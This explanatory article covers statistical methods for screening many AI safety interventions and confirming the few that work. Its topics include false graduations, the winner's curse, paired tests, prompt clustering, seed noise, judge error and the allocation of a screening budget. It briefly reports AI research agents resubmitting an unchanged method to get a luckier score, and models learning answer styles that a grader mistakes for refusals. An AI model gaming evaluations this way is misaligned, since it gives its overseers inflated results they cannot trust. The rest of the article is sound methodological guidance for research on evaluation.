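# Screening many AI safety interventions and confirming the few that work: adaptive multi-arm designs and the control of false graduations

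## What screening, graduation and confirmation mean

Screen-then-confirm testing is a method for finding the few interventions that work in a pool too large to test every candidate thoroughly. A small first test covers every candidate and removes the weak ones. The survivors go through a larger second test, which uses evidence that played no part in choosing them. In AI safety, the candidates are typically training recipes, system prompts, input filters or monitors that check a model's output. Some versions are adaptive. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline for drug companies and regulators, defines a trial as adaptive if it can be changed while it runs, based on the results so far, in ways specified before it starts. Dropping a weak candidate halfway through is one such change.

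The method comes from drug development. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*, phase 2 trials usually involve no more than several hundred people. Phase 3 trials usually include several hundred to several thousand, and they start only after preliminary evidence suggests that the drug works. Traditionally, each trial compared one drug with its own control group. Platform trials instead test several drugs against one shared control group, and many of them drop weak drugs and add new ones during the trial. *Efficiencies of platform clinical trials* (Saville and Berry, 2016) simulates the search for an effective drug when only 10% of the available drugs work. Testing one drug after another took 1,966 patients on average before a drug passed. Testing five at a time against a shared control took 1,528, and platforms that also replaced weak drugs took between 640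 and 1,085. The word "graduate" comes from I-SPY 2, a platform trial in breast cancer. *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer* (Rugo, Olopade and colleagues, 2016) describes that trial's first graduate.

### An example with forty recipes

Suppose a team has forty fine-tuning recipes that might make a language model less willing to help with harmful requests. Each recipe is a candidate, called an arm in trials. The team has to specify each one fully before scoring it, including the training examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. If the team changes a recipe's learning rate after seeing its score, the result is a forty-first candidate. The control is the same model with no recipe applied. It answers the same requests under the same sampling settings, and the same grader marks its answers.

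The outcome is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. In the screening stage, the team trains one model per recipe and tests each with 200 adversarial requests. Suppose the control gives a harmful answer to 60 of them, or 30%. A recipe graduates to the second stage if its model gives at least 12 fewer harmful answers than the control and does not get worse by more than a set margin on the guardrail measures, which are general capability and needless refusals. Without these guardrails, a recipe that taught the model to refuse everything would rank first.

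The confirmatory stage is a larger test of the graduates. The team retrains each one from new random starting points (seeds) and scores it on a held-out set of requests that nobody used to build or choose the recipes. The team writes down the pass mark before seeing any of these results.

A false graduation occurs when a recipe graduates without having the benefit claimed for it. One cause is luck, because in a sample of only 200 answers a useless recipe will sometimes produce 12 fewer harmful ones. Another is that the score can improve when the behaviour it is meant to measure does not, for instance because the model has learned a style of answer that the grader mistakes for a refusal. Cancer researchers know this second problem well. *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials* points out that phase 2 trials measure whether tumours respond to a drug, while phase 3 trials measure recurrence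 or death, and that the link between the two may be weak.

### Terms for the errors

The type I error rate is the probability that a test passes a candidate with no real effect. For the 12-answer rule it is about 10%, assuming that all answers are independent and that training runs don't differ. So if 36 of the forty recipes are useless, three or four will graduate. Power is the probability that a test passes a candidate with a real effect of a stated size. A recipe that truly cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 20% has a little over an 80% chance of passing. If the other four recipes are that good, about three will graduate.

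Testing many candidates calls for two more rates. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the candidates tested. If all forty recipes were useless and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the FWER would be 98.5%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the candidates declared effective. With 36 useless recipes and four good ones, the FDR is roughly one half, because the useless graduates slightly outnumber the good ones. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) notes that the two rates are equal when no candidate works, and that the FDR is less strict when some do.

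The winner's curse is the upward bias in the measured effect of a candidate chosen because it scored best. If none of the forty recipes had any effect, the best-scoring one would still appear, on average, to lower the attack success rate by about 7 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn of this bias in their own results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents proposed and tested training methods and the headline score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the same bias on language model leaderboards, points out that it persists even when the test questions are kept private, because it comes from sampling noise.

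*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) puts a size on the bias. On a fresh selection set, the measured gain of the best candidate exceeds its true gain on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, and κ is the expected number of standard deviations between the best candidate and the average, about 2.2 for forty candidates. h² is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from real differences between candidates. When the candidates are all about equally good, h² is close to zero and nearly all of the winner's lead is noise.

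A pass mark produces the same kind of bias even with a single candidate. In another calculation from that paper, a change makes a model worse, the measurement noise has a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm, and the developer keeps the change whenever it measures as an improvement. When the developer keeps it, the measured improvement averages about half the size of the true harm.

### How many graduates are real

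How many of a test's graduates actually work depends on the test's error rate, its power, and the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that work.

Take 100 candidates of which 10 work, and a screening test with a 10% type I error rate and 80% power. Eight of the 10 working candidates graduate. So do 9 of the 90 useless ones. Of the 17 graduates, 53% are false, although the test wrongly passes only one useless candidate in ten. In general, if p is the share of candidates that work, a the type I error rate and w the power, then

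false share of graduates = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + pw]

The 17 graduates then go through a confirmatory test with a 2.5% false positive rate and 90% power. On average, 7.2 of the 8 that work pass, along with about 0.2 of the 9 useless ones. The team confirms about seven interventions in total, and only 3% of what it confirms is useless.

This result depends on new evidence in the second stage. If the team reused the screening data with the 2.5% threshold, it would pass 2.5% of the original 90 useless candidates, or about 2.3, which is ten times as many as with new data.

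If only 2 of the 100 candidates work, the same two tests do much worse. Screening graduates 1.6 real candidates and 9.8 useless ones, so 86% of graduates are false. Confirmation leaves 1.4 real and about 0.25 useless, so roughly one confirmed candidate in seven does nothing. A team that expects so few successes needs a stricter second stage. Lowering the error rate there to 0.5% while keeping power at 90% would reduce the useless share of confirmed candidates to about 3%, but the confirmatory test would need to be some 40% larger.

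When there is only one stage, the standard 2.5% threshold gives less protection than it seems to. In Saville and Berry's simulation, a sponsor tests one drug after another at that threshold and stops at the first success. Each useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, but the sponsor tests so many of them that 22% of these programmes end with a useless drug.

### Why the first stage can be lenient

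*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* argues that the acceptable false positive rate should depend on the consequences of a false positive. Most researchers are used to 5% or 2.5%, but 10% or more can be acceptable, it argues, in phase 2, where a positive result leads to another trial and does not yet change how doctors treat patients. A false graduate wastes one confirmatory test, but a good candidate that fails screening is usually never tested again.

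People disagree about which of these two errors is worse. *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials* reports that researchers often consider it less serious to abandon a useful treatment, because doing so at least saves money. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017) take the opposite view in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*. They modelled 100 drugs, of which 25 work. With a 5% false-positive rate and 50% power in phase 2, which they take to be typical, followed by strict phase 3 testing, only 10.1 of the 25 good drugs got through. When they raised phase 2 power to 80%, 16.2 got through. With a 20% false-positive rate and 95% power, 19.2 did, and practically no useless drugs survived phase 3 in either case. Lowering the phase 2 false-positive rate to 1% while keeping power at 50% did not increase the number of good drugs that got through.

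Most of that improvement came from larger phase 2 trials, which doubled phase 2 costs. The lenient threshold accounts for the last step, from 16.2 to 19.2. That step added only 8% to phase 2 costs but 63% to phase 3 costs, because many more useless drugs went on to phase 3.

A safety team may not be able to enlarge its screening test. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter threshold lowers power. For example, a test with 80% power at a 10% error rate has about 56% power at a 2.5% error rate. The table compares these two thresholds, each followed by the same confirmatory test with a 2.5% error rate and 90% power.

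| Working candidates in 100 | Screening error rate | Real graduates | Useless graduates | Real after confirmation | Useless after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 5.6 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

When 10 candidates work, the strict screen saves nine confirmatory tests, but it loses two good candidates and keeps out, on average, less than a fifth of a useless one. The lenient screen therefore requires about four extra confirmatory tests for each extra good candidate. When only 2 candidates work, it requires about 18, and a team with expensive confirmation might reasonably choose the strict screen. Similarly, when Burt and colleagues assumed that 10% of drugs work instead of 25%, the advantage of the better-powered designs shrank, and the usual phase 2 design was the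 most profitable at high costs per patient.

Controlling the FWER at the screening stage is stricter still. Wason and Robertson call it overly conservative in phase 2, since the chosen treatments face another trial. To keep the chance of any false graduate among its 100 candidates to at most 5%, the team could give each candidate a 0.05% error rate. On the same data, power would then fall to about 12%, and on average only about one of the 10 working candidates would graduate.

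### What carries over badly from medicine

Drug trials cost far more than AI safety experiments. Burt and colleagues assumed $40 million for a phase 2 study and $163 million for phase 3. In AI safety, Chen and colleagues trained each method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and *ReSI* (2026) also uses short pilot runs to rank its candidates. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent roughly $18,000 on an entire search by nine AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. At these prices, a team can afford to retrain a recipe with several seeds or query the control again. It can also retest a sample of the candidates it rejected, which drug developers rarely do.

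The analogy does not extend to the data. A new drug trial enrols new patients, so its data are fresh, but an AI team tends to score every candidate, and every revision of it, on the same few hundred requests. Each further try gives a candidate another chance to pass by luck, and readers of the final result may never learn how many tries there were. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) raises this concern about cheap experiments and proposes that researchers disclose how many prompt versions they explored beforehand. Chen and colleagues also caught some of their AI agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

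## Measuring effects with small and mixed evaluation sets

A team that screens the same candidate twice will get two different scores, for several reasons. A different set of 200 adversarial requests would be a little easier or harder to refuse. The model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The AI judge that marks the answers makes mistakes. If the candidate is a training recipe, a new seed gives a somewhat different model.

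More prompts reduce only some of this noise. Suppose a team trains a recipe with s seeds and gives each of the resulting models the same n prompts, k times each. The variance of the average score is roughly

T/s + P/n + A/(s × n × k)

T is the variance between seeds in the model's true failure rate, P is the variance between prompts in its failure rate, and A is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. Using ten times as many prompts cuts the terms containing P and A to a tenth but does not change T/s. The formula leaves out the judge's bias because averaging doesn't change it. A judge that mistakes one refusal in twenty for a harmful answer will have the same error rate on 20,000 prompts as on 200.

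*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction. Averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repeats reduces the noise from each. This averaging doesn't reduce the effects of the scoring method, the model or the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes with those choices. A small pilot can show which source of variance is largest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, first estimates the variance from each source, then projects how much more reliable the scores would be with extra prompts, models or runs.

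### The standard error of a rate and of a difference

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in a measurement. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, with one answer each, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the forty-recipe example, the control gave harmful answers to 60 of 200 requests, or 30%, so its standard error is 3.2 points. Suppose a candidate gives 50 harmful answers, or 25%. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 4.5 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

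But both models answered the same prompts, and on most of them they did equally well or badly. Only the disagreements carry information about which is safer. Say the candidate fixes 17 of the control's failures and causes 7 new ones. With b fixes and c new failures, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here comes to 2.4 points. Pairing the answers has done as much as more than tripling the number of prompts.

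The sign test uses the same 24 disagreements. If the candidate made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 in either direction, which is 0.064.

Pairing can also lower the pass mark needed to keep the error rate near 10%. The earlier pass mark of 12 fewer harmful answers had a 10% error rate, assuming the two sets of answers were independent. When the results for a useless candidate and the control differ on about 24 of 200 shared prompts, a pass mark of 7 fewer harmful answers has an error rate of about 9%.

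Before a team has any data, it can't know how many disagreements to expect, but it can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). The paper compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's rate. For 200 prompts and a 30% failure rate, that would be 3.2 points. The candidate above has a smaller standard error because it behaves much like its control, as a lightly modified model often will.

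Wang also separates the noise between questions from the noise between repeated answers to the same question, and finds that the noise between answers is typically larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable at the 5% level if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A team that can't write more prompts can therefore often reduce the noise considerably by sampling several answers to each one, though the noise from the choice of prompts will remain.

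Safety scores contain a lot of answer noise that repeated sampling can average out. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), between 12% and 24% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance across five sampling seeds at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, 5% to 12% flipped. The judge caused some of those flips. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a 100-prompt attack test five times on each of six models and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points between runs, which include the randomness of the attack itself. A 5-point gain on a single run of that test would be very weak evidence of a real improvement.

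### Prompts that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that each prompt provides independent evidence, which is rarely true of evaluation sets. A typical set has several categories of harm, or many variants of a few templates, and a candidate that helps on one prompt in a group tends to help on the others.

The design effect measures the cost. For groups of m prompts each, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

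1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 8 categories of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so the 200 prompts carry as much information as about 59 independent ones. The standard error in the example rises from 2.4 points to 4.5, which cancels the benefit of pairing. Adding prompts to the same eight categories hardly helps. With 1,000 in each, the set would be equivalent to 79 independent prompts, and it could not exceed 80 however many were added. Spreading the original 200 over 40 categories, with 5 in each, would make them equivalent to 143.

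In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between gains, which may be smaller than the correlation between raw scores because a category's difficulty cancels out when both models do badly on it.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real results. In a test using arithmetic problems generated from templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. Extra variants of a template added little because they were so alike (ρ was about 0.74). The textbook formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase, but the measured increase was 3.5-fold, mainly because the comparison set used up a large part of a small pool of templates and so varied less than the formula assumes. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with ρ around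 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories were still worth only about 26 tasks drawn at random.

Correcting for this from the evaluation data alone is hard when there are few groups. In the ten-template design, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common remedy called the cluster bootstrap, raised this to 85%. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and used it to widen the intervals, they contained the true score at least 93% of the time. For the programming tasks, results from as few as three earlier systems gave a nearly adequate estimate of ρ. A team that has just screened forty candidates on the same prompts has results from far more systems to use for this estimate.

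Whether the design effect applies depends on the claim. If the claim is about harms in general, the eight categories are a sample of eight, and differences between them add to the uncertainty of the average. Those differences don't add to it if the categories are the complete list of harms that a product has to guard against. Qiu shows this with a set of mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of 35 groups, the scores varied about as much as the formula predicted. The extra variation disappeared when every draw had the same mix of groups.

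### Intervals and tests for small samples

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is an early guide to these methods for AI researchers, and it covers standard errors for grouped questions. A 95% interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluation sets are too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem. In their simulations of 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The method fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 requests, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The exact interval,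 calculated directly from the binomial distribution, runs from 0% to 7.1%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely has an upper limit of 7.0%.

A single category of 25 prompts has a similar problem. Two harmful answers give a rate of 8%, and the usual formula gives an interval from −3% to 19%. The Wilson interval, which adjusts the formula for small samples, runs from 2% to 25%, and the exact interval runs from 1% to 26%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single rate because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

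The advice for paired comparisons is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the two sets of answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated sets of 15 to 100 items and found that a simpler method, the Bonett–Price interval, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. This method adds one to the number of fixes and one to the number of new failures, then applies an adjusted version of the usual formula. For testing, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of the sign test, which is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For sets this small, both papers advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data to get an interval. When questions come in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups stayed accurate at every size in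 Bowyer and colleagues' comparison.

The 17-to-7 result shows how much the choice can matter:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | p = 0.039, interval 0.2 to 9.8 points |
| Mid-p sign test | p = 0.043 |
| Exact sign test | p = 0.064 |
| Bonett–Price interval | 0.05 to 9.9 points |

At a 5% threshold, whether the candidate passes depends on the method, so a team that chooses its method after seeing these numbers can choose the result. At a lenient screening threshold of 10%, the candidate passes with every method. None of these methods accounts for the grouping into eight categories. If the categories are a sample from a larger set, a simple alternative is to compute the gain in each category and run an ordinary t-test on the eight gains. With the correlation assumed above, the 95% interval would be roughly 5 points plus or minus 10.6.

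### Training seeds

A team cannot detect seed noise from a single trained model, however it analyzes the results. Suppose a recipe's true attack success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The paired test above has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the total uncertainty about the recipe is 3.8 points. Testing the same model on 2,000 prompts would reduce this to 3.1 points. Training three models and testing each on the original 200 prompts would reduce it to 3.0 or less, and the team would grade less than a third as many answers.

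Three points is plausible for small models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two seeds produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Part of that gap comes from answer sampling, but much of it is probably due to the seed.

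Some methods' results vary widely between seeds. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two ways of making an openly released model resist harmful fine-tuning. In the main experiment, which used one seed, RepNoise had the lower (better) harmful score under two attack settings. With two more seeds, the order reversed in both. Across the three seeds, RepNoise's scores had standard deviations of 15 and 20 points, while BECON's were below 2. Averaged over seeds, BECON was ahead in one setting and about level with RepNoise in the other, so a screen using only the first seed would have promoted the wrong method, or at best a very unreliable one.

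A large effect can be detected with few seeds. *DACE* (2026), a safety-training method that pits an attacking model against a defending one, beat its rival on the core safety measures by margins 10 to 100 times the spread between three seeds. On harmless requests and instruction following, the two methods differed by so little that the paper treats the differences as seed noise. Three seeds were enough to establish the safety gain, but they would not be enough to show that a candidate stays within a tight margin on a guardrail measure.

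The base model is a further source of variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models, built from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked on a model, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though the uncertainty on these shares is wide. Differences between pretraining runs can't explain why one candidate beats another when all start from the same base model, but they can explain why the winner does less well on a later base model.

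The pretraining run also affects which attacks work. Chang and colleagues took the prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on related models. These prompts broke a model with a new safety-training seed 99% as often, but a model from a new pretraining run only 93% as often. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds and in 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. So a team can keep its attack set when it retrains a recipe on the same base model, but should expect the set to become less effective when the base model changes.

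### The judge and the question format

Rerunning the same judge changes results little. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), results moved by at most 0.6 points when one judge graded 3,771 records at different temperatures, while slightly rewording the judge's instructions moved them by 1 to 5 points. Differences between judges can be much larger. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of benchmark scores by test scenario, generated answer and judge. On one conversation benchmark, differences in how harshly the judges graded accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the final score, because averaging over many scenarios had already removed most of the variance from other sources.

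A judge that is equally harsh on the control and the candidate has little effect on a screen, because most of the harshness cancels out in the difference. The more serious problem is the one mentioned earlier, where the model learns a style of answer that the judge misclassifies as a refusal. Adding prompts doesn't fix this, because the false gain appears on all of them.

High agreement with human graders does not rule this out. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

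Arawjo recommends using prediction-powered inference to correct the judge's error. The judge grades everything, people grade a random subset, and the team uses the subset to estimate and subtract the judge's error. Suppose the judge finds a gain of 5 points on 200 prompts, and people also grade both models' answers to 50 of those prompts, chosen at random. On those 50, the judge finds a gain of 6 points and people find a gain of 2, so the judge overstates the gain by 4 points and the corrected estimate is 1 point. That estimate is noisy because the correction comes from only 50 prompts, and the interval has to reflect this. Arawjo's version also gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human grades poorly, and requires at least 15 human labels. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents another framework that assesses the judge and answers the main research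 question in one analysis.

Question format can shift scores as much as many interventions do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps or model calls. The main study has 60,112 scored answers. A separate experiment put each of 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, directly and through a scaffold that showed the full question to several copies of the model, for a total of 4,400 answers.

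| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

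Higher scores are better throughout. The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores also depends on the model. On sycophancy, it was 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 33 points for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice form and Opus ranked first in the open-ended form.

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of scoring. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences in measurement, not in the models' underlying safety. The control with facts about AI has only 10 questions, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 points, too wide to show that format makes no difference there. The figures have also changed since an earlier post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which gave a BBQ gap of 16.2 points and a multiple-choice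 score of 83.0%. The paper now gives that score as 94.3%.

A candidate can mislead a screening team if it changes the question format without anyone noticing. One of Gringras's scaffolds, map-reduce, splits each question into parts, gives them to separate model calls and combines the results. It lowered average measured safety by 7.3 points. Most of those calls never received the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth recovered nothing. A team that screens scaffolds or system prompts should check what text reaches the model, and score the control and the candidate the same way.

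### When a candidate helps against some failures only

Averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, Opus scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy questions and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, but the average over all the models tested changed by only 0.4 points. Averaging across categories of harm can also hide differences, since a recipe might reduce help with cyberattacks and do nothing about self-harm.

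A team with eight categories of 25 prompts can analyse each one separately. This makes no assumption about how the categories relate, but each estimate has a standard error of about 7 points. It can also pool everything into one average, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, and treat the result as true of every category. A hierarchical model falls between these. It assumes that the true gains in the eight categories are scattered around a common average, and it pulls each category's estimate towards that average:

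estimate = w × (the category's own gain) + (1 − w) × (the average gain)

with w = τ²/(τ² + s²). Here s is the standard error within a category and τ is the standard deviation of the true gains. If the categories really differ a lot, w is close to 1 and the model nearly gives the separate results. If they are alike, w is close to 0 and it nearly gives the pooled one.

The table compares the three approaches in simple cases. Under each approach, an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero counts as a benefit. The hierarchical model uses the true value of τ.

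| True gains | Probability of | Separate | Pooled | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in any category | declaring a benefit in at least one | 18% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 12 points in seven, none in the eighth | detecting the gain in a given one of the seven | 40% | 99% | 83% |
| 12 points in seven, none in the eighth | declaring a benefit in the eighth | 2.5% | 99% | 49% |
| 20 points in one, none in the other seven | detecting the gain in that one | 82% | 17% | 57% |
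| 20 points in one, none in the other seven | declaring a benefit in a given other one | 2.5% | 17% | 1% |

When the candidate works in almost every category, the hierarchical model doubles the chance of detecting the gain in any one of them. In this case τ is about 4 points and w is about 0.25, so three quarters of each category's estimate comes from the average. In the category where the candidate does nothing, this borrowing produces an estimated gain of about 8 points on average, and the model falsely detects a benefit about half the time. When the candidate works in only one category, borrowing shrinks a real gain of 20 points to about 11 and makes it easier to miss.

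*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's software and guide for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, recommends such models especially for sets with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It says that users don't need to adjust for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything at once. The first row of the table supports this claim. Separate tests find a benefit in at least one category for 18% of useless candidates, and shrinkage removes that excess. But this protection depends on the categories being as alike as the model assumes, and it doesn't limit the error rate in a category that differs from the others.

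There is good evidence that ignoring the groups altogether is worse. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which also promotes the HiBayES software, compares four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. Methods that ignored the structure gave biased estimates that could make two models appear to differ when they didn't. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than a cluster bootstrap's.

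In practice a team also has to estimate τ, and eight small categories provide little information about it. In about a third of repeats of the example with one exception, the eight measured gains will differ by no more than noise alone would produce. Simple methods then set τ to zero, which turns the hierarchical model into full pooling. A Bayesian model avoids that extreme by averaging over possible values of τ, but its answer depends a good deal on which values the team considered plausible beforehand.

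A sensible compromise is to use the hierarchical estimate to decide whether a candidate is promising overall, and to report the separate estimates next to it. Claiming that a candidate works against one particular harm requires enough prompts from that category alone. Detecting a 12-point gain with 90% power and a 2.5% error rate takes roughly 90 prompts, compared with the 25 in the example.

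## Dividing the screening budget and dropping weak candidates

Suppose a team has 32 candidates and can grade 16,000 answers to adversarial requests. The simplest plan is equal allocation, in which the team tests each candidate on 500 prompts and looks at the results only at the end. The analysis is easy, and the team learns as much about the fifth-best candidate as about the best. But if most candidates are useless, most of the budget goes to testing them.

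Three other methods shift the budget towards the better candidates during the screen. Multi-arm multi-stage designs drop candidates that do too poorly against the control, successive halving drops the worse half in each round, and response-adaptive allocation gives more prompts to candidates that are doing well.

### How much of the budget the control needs

Under any of these methods, the control needs more answers than any single candidate does, because every comparison uses it. If the control's score is 3 points too high by chance, every candidate appears 3 points better than it is.

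Say k candidates get n answers each and the control gets n₀. If all the answers are independent and equally variable, the variance of each measured gain is proportional to 1/n + 1/n₀. Spending k more answers on the candidates, one each, lowers this by about 1/n². Spending the same k answers on the control lowers it by about k/n₀². The best split is where these are equal, which gives

n₀ = √k × n

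For 32 candidates, √k is 5.7, so the control gets 5.7 times as many answers as each candidate. The 16,000 answers divide into 425 per candidate and about 2,400 for the control. At a failure rate of 30%, the standard error of a measured gain is 2.4 percentage points. If the control and each candidate got 485 answers, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the team would need about 50% more answers in total to bring it back to 2.4.

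The simulation study *Effects of Allocation Method and Time Trends* traces this rule to the statistician Charles Dunnett, who found in 1955 that the exact optimum for his test was slightly below √k. Trials often follow the rule roughly. STAMPEDE, a large prostate cancer trial, began with five experimental arms and, according to *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, assigned twice as many patients to the control as to each experimental arm. The rule would give a ratio of 2.2 to 1.

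In AI work, the candidates and the control usually answer the same prompts, so extra control answers only reduce the noise between repeated answers to a prompt. Let A again be the variance of that noise, and let D be the variance between prompts in the candidate's true gain. If each of the k candidates answers each prompt once, the best number of control answers per prompt is √(kA/(A + D)), which is four with 32 candidates and A equal to D.

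### Dropping candidates at planned looks

In a multi-arm multi-stage (MAMS) design, the team decides in advance when it will look at the results and how well a candidate must do at each look to stay in. It compares each candidate with the control, never with the other candidates, and permanently drops those that fall short. The team then collects more data on the remaining candidates and adds it to what it already has. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* explains that the team can use an outcome at the early looks that is available sooner than the one it uses at the final look.

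STAMPEDE is a well-documented example. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes its four stages. The first three use failure-free survival and the last uses overall survival. The trial measures benefit by the hazard ratio, the rate of bad outcomes in a treated group divided by the rate in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

| Stage | Outcome | Control-group events before the look | Hazard ratio needed to continue | One-sided significance level | Power |
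|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 114 | 1.00 or lower | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 215 | 0.92 or lower | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 334 | 0.89 or lower | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | Overall survival | 400 | (final test) | 2.5% | 90% |

At the first look, the trial drops only treatments that are doing worse than the control, and the cut-off becomes stricter at later looks. At the second look, in 2011, the painkiller celecoxib had a hazard ratio of 0.98, above the 0.92 cut-off, so the trial stopped recruiting to both arms that included the drug. At the third look, the trial could drop a treatment with a ratio of 0.90, which would suggest some benefit but too little to justify recruiting more patients. A treatment that truly lowers the rate of bad outcomes by a quarter has an 83% chance of passing all four stages.

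A safety team could use the first three significance levels to screen its 32 candidates, checking the results after 200, 400 and 800 answers per candidate. If 28 candidates are useless, the team will drop about 14 of them at the first check and about eight at the second, and fewer than three will pass the third. If all four good candidates stay in, the 32 candidates will use about 14,000 answers in total, which leaves 2,000 for the control.

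The team can't know in advance how many answers the screen will need. If all 32 candidates passed the first two looks, it would need 25,600 answers before the third look. A MAMS screen can also end early with no survivors, which is the right result when no candidate works. Looks that can only drop candidates don't raise the false positive rate, but looks that can also declare success do, unless the thresholds account for them.

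### Successive halving

Successive halving, also called sequential halving, comes from research on bandit problems, where someone has to choose among options with unknown payoffs. The team divides its budget equally among rounds. In each round, it divides that round's share equally among the remaining candidates, ranks them and drops the worse half.

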